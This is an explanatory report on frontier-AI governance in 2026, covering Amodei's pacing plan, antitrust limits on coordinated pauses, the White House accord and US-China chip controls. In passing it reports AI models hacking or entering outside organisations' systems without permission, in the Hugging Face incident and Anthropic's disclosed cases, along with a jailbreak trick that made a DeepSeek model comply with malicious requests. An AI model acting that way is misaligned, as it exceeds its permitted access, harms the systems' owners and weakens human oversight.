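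To spread the first step, Amodei was relying partly on a theory he calls the "Race to the Top", that a company can get its rivals to follow its example. In his November essay, he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice. He wrote that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He also wanted a law, and in September had called for governments to require every frontier company to admit evaluators. Three days after the essay, the House science committee met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face at a briefing on incidents of lost control over AI, according to EconoTimes.

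By December 15, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready for government support of embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

By the end of November other companies had moved towards the promise without clearly matching it. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, so Anthropic's rivals already had some experience with outside assessment. Those pilots were temporary, however, and Amodei had asked for continuing access. Companies that signed a White House accord in September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, a looser commitment that an occasional audit could satisfy. When Amodei reviewed progress on the first step in November, he cited Anthropic's own evaluators and that accord, but no similar team at a rival.

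Altman and Amodei also differed over how much the companies could do without the government. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need its support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company can act alone without either, for example by admitting evaluators or delaying a launch, but an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic on how fast both may develop AI would raise antitrust questions.

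## Antitrust law: why rivals may lobby together but not agree to slow down

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to hold back their next models for six months, the government and their own customers could sue them under antitrust law. But they could almost certainly join in asking Congress to impose the same delay on everyone without breaking that law, even if the delay hurt a smaller rival. This is one reason the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies agree on limits, relies on government support.

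### Why a joint delay may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering any justification. They usually treat agreements to limit output this way. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

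The labs would want a court to apply the rule of reason instead. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that rule to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. The Court still struck the limits down. AI labs can build models without one another's agreement, so they would have a weaker case for applying that rule.

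A safety argument might not help the labs much under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs that said competition was making AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by tests, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the labs. Even so, a lab's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation.

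### Why asking for a law is protected

The protection for joint lobbying is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned for state laws that would hurt long-distance truckers, sometimes through groups that only appeared independent. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint attempts to persuade a government to pass or enforce laws. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a union and large coal companies had pressed the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that small coal companies would struggle to pay. The Court held that such lobbying was lawful even if its purpose was to eliminate competition.

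A lab therefore does not break antitrust law by lobbying for a licensing rule that it knows will hurt startups, though people may call the result regulatory capture.

The doctrine has a sham exception for companies that use a government process to harm a rival and do not care about the outcome. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Court allowed a suit against trucking firms accused of opposing their rivals' licence applications regardless of merit. When the alleged sham is a lawsuit, *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) requires a court to find the suit objectively baseless before considering motive. The exception might apply to a lab that filed one groundless complaint after another to keep a competitor's model stuck in government review, but not to one that actually wants a limit on the pace of AI development, even if its reasons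 are selfish.

Labs could more easily lose the antitrust protection for joint lobbying by stopping work to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this boycott was illegal per se, even though the lawyers were trying to change government policy. By the same reasoning, labs could not legally agree to withhold new models until Congress passed a pacing law.

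Lobbying a private body is also riskier. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit had helped pack a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Court refused to protect the scheme, even though many governments adopted the association's code. Labs could face the same problem in an industry-funded standards body like the one Hassabis proposed, depending on how much authority the government gave it. Lower courts have disagreed about whether the doctrine covers lobbying foreign governments, which an international campaign would require.

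### A letter, a safety finding and a release date

If three competing labs signed a letter asking Congress to limit the pace of AI development, Noerr-Pennington would protect the letter, and the labs could meet to draft it and share the cost of promoting it. It would not protect a side deal to slow down made at the same meeting. The July employees' letter carried even less antitrust risk, since the signatories acted in a personal capacity and did not promise to slow down.

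Suppose one lab finds a way around its model's safeguards and warns the other two. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and allow this, because the warning makes all three products safer and each lab still decides for itself what to do. The warning becomes riskier if the lab adds that the fix will delay its launch until May. Launch dates are commercially sensitive, and a court might treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit.

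Finally, suppose all three labs have models ready in March and privately agree to release them in September. A court would probably find this illegal per se, even if the labs sincerely feared what the models could do. If 10 million subscribers each overpaid by $2 a month during the six-month delay, they would lose $120 million. Antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, or $360 million here, and could collect all of it from any one lab.

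The result would be different if one lab publicly announced a delay and the other two independently chose to follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint should be dismissed if it alleges parallel behaviour without facts suggesting an agreement.

Customers have already brought this kind of claim. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit alleging that the companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The executives' public praise for the essay would not by itself prove an agreement, but it shows why their lawyers might want them to be careful about what they say to one another.

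### "Coordinated pausing"

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out how AI developers might pause together when one of them discovers a dangerous capability. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and pauses work on similar models. Other developers, once told, pause their own similar models. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only once the models meet a safety threshold. The paper leaves open both the danger threshold and the definition of "similar". Later legal analysis, including Felstead's, builds on this scheme.

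They described four versions. The last column of the table draws mainly on Felstead's later analysis.

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Who enforces it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after a failed test | Nobody | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | The other labs, through contractual penalties | High, because it may be illegal per se |
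| Mutual auditor | Each lab's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Uncertain |
| Pausing requirement | A law | A regulator | Low, because the labs are obeying the law |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor struck the best balance between what would be useful and what labs might accept, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. They suggested that labs could reduce the antitrust risk by making their pledges independently, having the auditor pass on warnings, not sharing commercial secrets and not retaliating against companies that stayed out. They also warned that American courts might not accept public benefit as a defence.

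Having labs make their promises to an auditor may not solve the antitrust problem. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, which named all eight. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors from the way they responded. Labs that each promised an auditor to stop when a rival's model failed would likewise know that the others had made the same promise. Felstead considers this arrangement more defensible than a direct contract, but points out that one firm's failed test would still restrict another firm's output. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation ready to be the auditor, ARC Evals (now METR). METR's work at Anthropic does not raise this problem by itself, because Anthropic has not promised METR that it will stop when a rival's model fails.

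Commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more effective, but Felstead notes that they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. There are also good antitrust reasons to be suspicious of a pause. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that a leading lab might dishonestly trigger one to hold back its competitors, and that a lagging lab might want one to catch up.

### Ways round the problem

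Felstead argues that a statute would be the cleanest solution. If the law required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, they would not need to conspire to do so. They could also lobby for the statute together under Noerr-Pennington, but Congress would have to pass it.

**A government order** works in much the same way if the agency has the legal power to issue it. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June under export controls, it was obeying the Commerce Department and did not need a deal with OpenAI. But official encouragement is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials knew about the scheme and approved. The Court held that officials' knowledge and approval gave the companies no immunity without authority from Congress.

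In an advance opinion, an agency tells companies how it views a particular plan. The Justice Department issues these as business review letters, and the FTC issues them as advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that they often take months, which is too slow for urgent safety problems. General guidance could be quicker to use, but it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since asked for comments on replacing them.

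An exemption would protect companies from those suits as well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research more leniently but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress created a closer precedent in 2015, when it exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats. The Justice Department and the FTC had already said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to such sharing, but companies remained uncertain until Congress acted 20 months later.

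In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar exemption for AI in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). A fuller version followed on July 23 in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), sponsored by Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. The Senate bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that could lead to such dangers.

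Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, but would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. A lab whose lead happened to benefit from the delay might find that hard to prove. The government could also seek an injunction if the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

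The Senate bill would exempt the notice of a joint delay from public disclosure, so customers might not learn why a model was late. It also explicitly excludes price-fixing and boycotts from its protection for information sharing, but not from its protection for joint delays. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose should exclude most abuses, though a clearer ban would be easier to enforce. Latta's version would give the agencies more control by requiring companies to notify the FTC as well, and by ending their exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition.

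### What the companies asked for and what officials answered

Anthropic had already asked for clarity on antitrust rules, and Google endorsed the July bill. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Google's John Connell praised the bill's "clear rules of the road" for sharing threat intelligence and developing standards, but did not mention joint delays. By the autumn, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

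The headline indicates that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had already doubted the companies' sincerity in September because they were asking for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson dissented when the FTC withdrew its collaboration guidelines in 2024, so he does not oppose all guidance.

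Other officials were less definite. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be a "giant" in AI without unlawful collaboration between companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that a top American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. The EU chief's view in that headline is almost the reverse of the labs' argument that competition makes AI more dangerous. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, so an American exemption would not protect labs that sell in Europe.

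Congress was more receptive, at least for a while. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. In mid-November, experts were still debating whether the labs needed an exemption.

### Is antitrust law an excuse?

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller objects more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests because several existing routes offer some protection.

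Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards body could handle the problem under existing law. A third objected to letting agencies trade competition for safety at all, since they might then trade it for other political goals. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or publish a count, so their answers are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many antitrust lawyers accept them.

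Just Security's article makes the best case that the fear is real. It cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meserole said antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. American labs have a strong commercial interest in stopping Chinese competitors from doing this, so they were probably not using antitrust law as an excuse. The article was written by people whose organisation advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, so it is not a neutral source.

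The fear of antitrust liability seems exaggerated for sharing safety findings and justified for agreeing on a release date. It does not excuse a lab that refuses to take steps it could take alone. A lab that wants to show its concern is sincere could submit a specific, limited plan to the Justice Department and publish the reply. The reply would not prevent private lawsuits, but Congress would learn from it whether existing law blocks the plan.

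## The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, seventeen days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, bring in outside auditors and have their boards oversee the work. They did not promise to slow down, and the government took on no duties.

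### How Trump and Congress first reacted

Trump dismissed the warnings the day after the essay appeared. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). He also said, "Whoever wins AI wins." By then the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's AI lab and Musk's company were calling for a slower pace, though it is unclear whether he meant them.

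David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar and still advised him, responded that the labs should slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that they did not need Congress to do so, and he rejected an emergency moratorium. Sacks and Johnson were right that nothing obliges a lab to train its next model, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and coordinating a slowdown with them risks an antitrust suit.

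Johnson was more open to legislation than Sacks. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but he did not want Congress to rush into rules it did not yet understand. He asked for a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main labs. The September 29 event was roughly what he had asked for, although only Trump and the executives signed the accord.

Members of Congress who wanted AI rules disagreed about what they should be. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and send violators to prison for up to 20 years. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a much narrower plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen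 demanded that OpenAI submit its models to federal safety reviews. Only the Sanders and Casar plan would have affected the labs' speed, and it would have stopped them. None of these politicians was proposing Amodei's middle course of continuing development under a limit.

His essay persuaded at least one Republican. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said it had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up, but he did not yet have a vote in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called a meeting of his members to decide what they wanted. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". Basu thought agreement on a federal law was almost unimaginable in 2026 and unlikely before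 early 2029, since any serious bill would have to survive Trump's veto.

### Trump at the United Nations

On September 22 Trump addressed the UN General Assembly, less than an hour after Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". "Pacing" was the labs' own word. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Guterres also had a new brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which had studied the Hugging Face incident and warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. He wanted the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them.

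Trump replied that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. In remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He also claimed that the people predicting disaster from AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Borenstein traced the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report about the danger of passing 1.5°C of warming, which is a very different prediction. The comparison also fails because many of the AI warnings came from the companies whose growth Trump wanted to protect.

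Trump said that the government would watch AI closely through the Justice Department. But the department enforces existing laws, and no federal law limited how fast a company could develop AI. Its most relevant power over the pace of development was antitrust law, which it could use against labs that agreed to slow down.

Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Altman and Amodei were heading to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump had just rejected. The Security Council was due to discuss controls on AI the next day. After his speech, there was little chance that Trump would sign any statement of US support for an international effort to pace AI. A proposed hotline with Beijing for AI incidents was a separate matter.

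### What the companies signed

Six executives signed the accord a week later. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, and chief executive Sundar Pichai for Google. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Altman was on stage at the company's developer conference that day. Trump also signed the document and posted it on Truth Social. It is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and has one page of text and one of signatures.

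Zuckerberg had complained in July that rival labs' talk was full of doom, and Huang had opposed Amodei all year. An accord that all three could sign was never likely to limit the pace of AI development.

The terms appear almost in full in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company agrees to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

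1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
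4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve.

The accord's structure resembles the way large companies already organise their financial reporting. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives of listed companies answer for their internal controls and put independent directors in charge of dealing with the outside auditors. The act also set up a body to inspect the auditors and made it a crime to knowingly certify false accounts, but the accord has no equivalent of either provision.

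The accord's fourth layer addresses a weakness that the Hugging Face incident exposed. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have acted on those warnings, but only if its directors were willing to overrule the executives. None of the four layers would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, tell the government or stop training.

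In one respect, the accord covers more than the regulation Amodei proposed in June, under which the government would test models and could block their release. The companies' controls begin during training, so they could catch problems that Apollo Research had argued a test just before release would miss.

### What "morally binding" amounts to

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies also seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

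The lack of publicity matters more for a moral promise than for a legal one. A regulator can punish a company on the basis of a confidential report, but if the only penalty is embarrassment, it works only when the public finds out. A company that failed its audit could avoid embarrassment by telling nobody outside the boardroom.

The Federal Trade Commission might still be able to act against a company that breaks its commitments, because it can act against deceptive business practices and has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. A company that advertised an independent audit and never had one might face a similar case. Proving that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls would be much harder, because the signatories did not define the word.

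Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Buyers of shares can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had stronger legal reasons to describe these risks accurately to investors than to keep its promises in the accord.

Even if every company kept every promise, the accord would not change the incentive to race. It does not forbid racing, so in the earlier example of two labs, the fine *p* is zero. Auditors might raise *q*, the chance of catching a lab that races, but the expected fine *qp* would still be zero.

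### The request and the result

The companies and their employees had made several different requests since June, and the table sets the main ones beside what the accord contains.

| | What they had asked for | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| **Pacing** | Tools for pacing (the July letter); limits on the rate of progress (Amodei, September) | No limit and no work on tools |
| **International effort** | US support for joint development of those tools; later, an agreement with authoritarian governments | Nothing |
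| **Outside evaluators** | Continuing, employee-like access at every frontier company, required by law | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| **Legal force** | A federal law | A voluntary promise that may become law "over time" |
| **Enforcement** | Government power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model | No stated penalty |

The accord kept outside evaluation, but in a weaker form. A company could probably comply with a short annual visit from an auditor, which is far less than METR's access at Anthropic. The accord also kept common safety standards, part of the second step in Amodei's plan, as a subject for the companies' regular meetings. Trump's signature does not protect those meetings from antitrust law, so the companies would still be at legal risk if they used the meetings to agree on release dates.

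The accord left out pacing, the international effort and any role for the government. The missing government role is the most striking change from July. More than a thousand employees had asked the US government to act, and it responded by publishing a list of commitments by their employers.

The accord also describes the problem differently from the July letter. The letter said that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, so the employees wanted outside help. The accord starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This principle is sensible for preventing accidents inside one lab, but it does not help with a race, in which each lab can behave responsibly by its own standards and still have to go faster than it would like.

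The accord also left out other ideas from the summer. In June, according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Hassabis had proposed something similar. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, but the accord created no body with such powers.

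### Three readings of the accord

Basu reported that Sacks credited Trump in a post on X, writing that the labs were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord fits what Sacks had been saying since mid-September, when he told the labs to restrain themselves without using Washington to restrain their competitors. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

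Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He also adopted some of the White House's language, saying that if the companies worked with the president, "we can win safely". His view of the accord as a start rests mainly on one sentence in the text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The sentence has no date and commits nobody to drafting anything. But Trump, who had spent the month rejecting new rules, signed a document that leaves open the possibility of compulsory outside audits, and anyone lobbying for such a law can now quote it to him. A law that codified "these steps" would cover controls and audits but not a speed limit, and Amodei would have to win that argument separately.

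Newsweek's commentary made the bluntest criticism. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it argued that morality is a poor way to regulate a potentially devastating technology, because AI cannot conceive of morality and few people associate morality with corporate boardrooms. The point about AI is irrelevant, because the promise binds executives, not models. The point about boardrooms is fairer. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) had already warned that relying on such promises indefinitely could produce a decade of voluntary commitments with "no enforceable accountability".

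People on all sides agreed that the accord was self-regulation, and some thought that was its merit. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Amodei's hope that a voluntary promise can lead to rules has a precedent. In July 2023 seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made safety promises to President Biden. The White House announced at the same time, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it was developing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Congress never passed the legislation, but Biden issued the order three months later, and its binding rules lasted about fifteen months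 before Trump cancelled them. In 2026 the White House announced no such next step, and it had already tried one voluntary arrangement that summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House agreed a framework for frontier models with the leading companies in early August and kept the details private.

### What followed by December

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the only legally binding document Trump signed on September 29, is an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. In 2023, OpenAI had used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far beyond any that existed, and Sanders and Casar wanted to ban superintelligence in roughly that sense. If Congress adopted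 Trump's usage, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover spam filters unless its drafters redefined the term.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026), the group will work to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It will also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

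Trump did not give the Force the job of checking whether companies keep the accord. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's centre for testing AI models. Ferguson's position could matter, though, because the FTC is the agency most able to pursue a company for a deceptive promise. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) noted that Trump still opposed slowing AI development, arguing that restrictions could help China.

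The accord does not oblige companies to report future accidents or specify who should be told. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. European regulators were in a stronger position. OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to soften the EU's AI law. It has since told the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces that law, about the Hugging Face incident, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which contrasted this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

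METR's work at Anthropic was the best-documented outside assessment of the autumn, but it did not result from the accord, because it had begun in August. METR's November report measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models, whereas the accord calls for auditors to check whether a company's safety controls work. The signatories set no date for a first audit, so a company that had not hired an auditor by December could still claim to be keeping its promise.

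Congress had not turned the four layers into law by the end of November, when Amodei was still explaining what a federal law should contain. Trump's order on terminology had given his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to send Congress a proposed definition of "super intelligence".

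## Lobbying for an agreement with China

Commitments by American companies do not bind Chinese labs, so Anthropic wants the US government to seek an agreement with China. It also wants the government to keep advanced chips from Chinese labs and stop them from copying American models. In November, Amodei restated the last step of his plan as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". These aims may conflict, because a lead over China gives American negotiators leverage, but China has little reason to sign an agreement if it expects to stay behind.

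### Anthropic's case for leading first

Anthropic makes the argument most fully in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and by 2028 has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it leaves gaps in them and Chinese labs stay a few months behind. Anthropic thinks talks on safety would go better in the first future, because Washington would have more leverage over Beijing. A long lead would also give American labs time to test their models properly. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

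Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs are less careful. By its count, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government's testing centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about safeguards against misuse, but weak evidence about whether Chinese labs would keep an agreement to slow down.

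The paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs keep up partly by evading the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is possible because the controls cover chip sales but not remote rental. The House voted 369 to 22 in January to extend the controls to remote rental, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation of American models is illegal.

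In his September essay, Amodei similarly asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believed these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily Online, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*).

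In the same essay, Amodei worried that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If the world needs a limit that soon, a lead that takes three years to build will come too late to help negotiate it. Anthropic could reply that America already has far more chips than China and can bargain with that advantage now, but then America doesn't need to widen its lead before talks begin.

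### How large the lead is

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in intelligence, but said such estimates were uncertain. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, ranked above most models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

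Comparisons of released models leave out those that labs keep to themselves. Altman told Politico in October that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than the best from any Chinese company, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). Chinese labs may be holding models back too, since Anthropic noted in May that they seemed to be keeping their best work proprietary.

An eight-month lead would have to grow by half, and a four-month lead would have to triple, to reach even the lower end of Anthropic's target. Neither lead gives American labs much room to slow down alone.

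### Why the same measures could prevent a deal

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the problem from Beijing's side. If the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

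The earlier example of two labs gives a partial answer. Each lab gets 3 if both go slowly and 2 if both race. Suppose chip controls lower the Chinese lab's payoff by 1 whatever it does. It then gets 1 without a deal, 2 with a deal that keeps the controls, and 3 with a deal that lifts them. So the controls make a deal more attractive to China only if the United States is willing to lift them in return, and "holding the line" gives up that bargaining power.

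A better argument for keeping the controls is that a lab that goes slowly may need fewer chips, so a shortage would mostly hurt a lab that races, much as a fine would. But the American lab would not face the same penalty. It would still get a payoff of 4 by racing while the Chinese lab went slowly, so the Chinese government would want firm evidence that the American lab was not racing.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) take a position between these two. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat works only if China believes that signing would end it. Belfield's idea of selling the most advanced chips only to countries with certified AI regulation is one way to give China that assurance, since it could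 gain access to chips by accepting inspection.

### OpenAI, Google and Nvidia

OpenAI's position on chip controls is unclear. *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July Altman described the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarian states, while Anthropic pressed for tighter chip controls. Three months later, Altman told Politico that he disagreed with controls meant to benefit only Americans. He argued that blocking hardware would not solve the long-term problem because a model's weights can travel over the internet. A week after Huxiu published its account of the interview, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report in which congressional aides and lobbyists said that OpenAI had stopped pushing for the controls.

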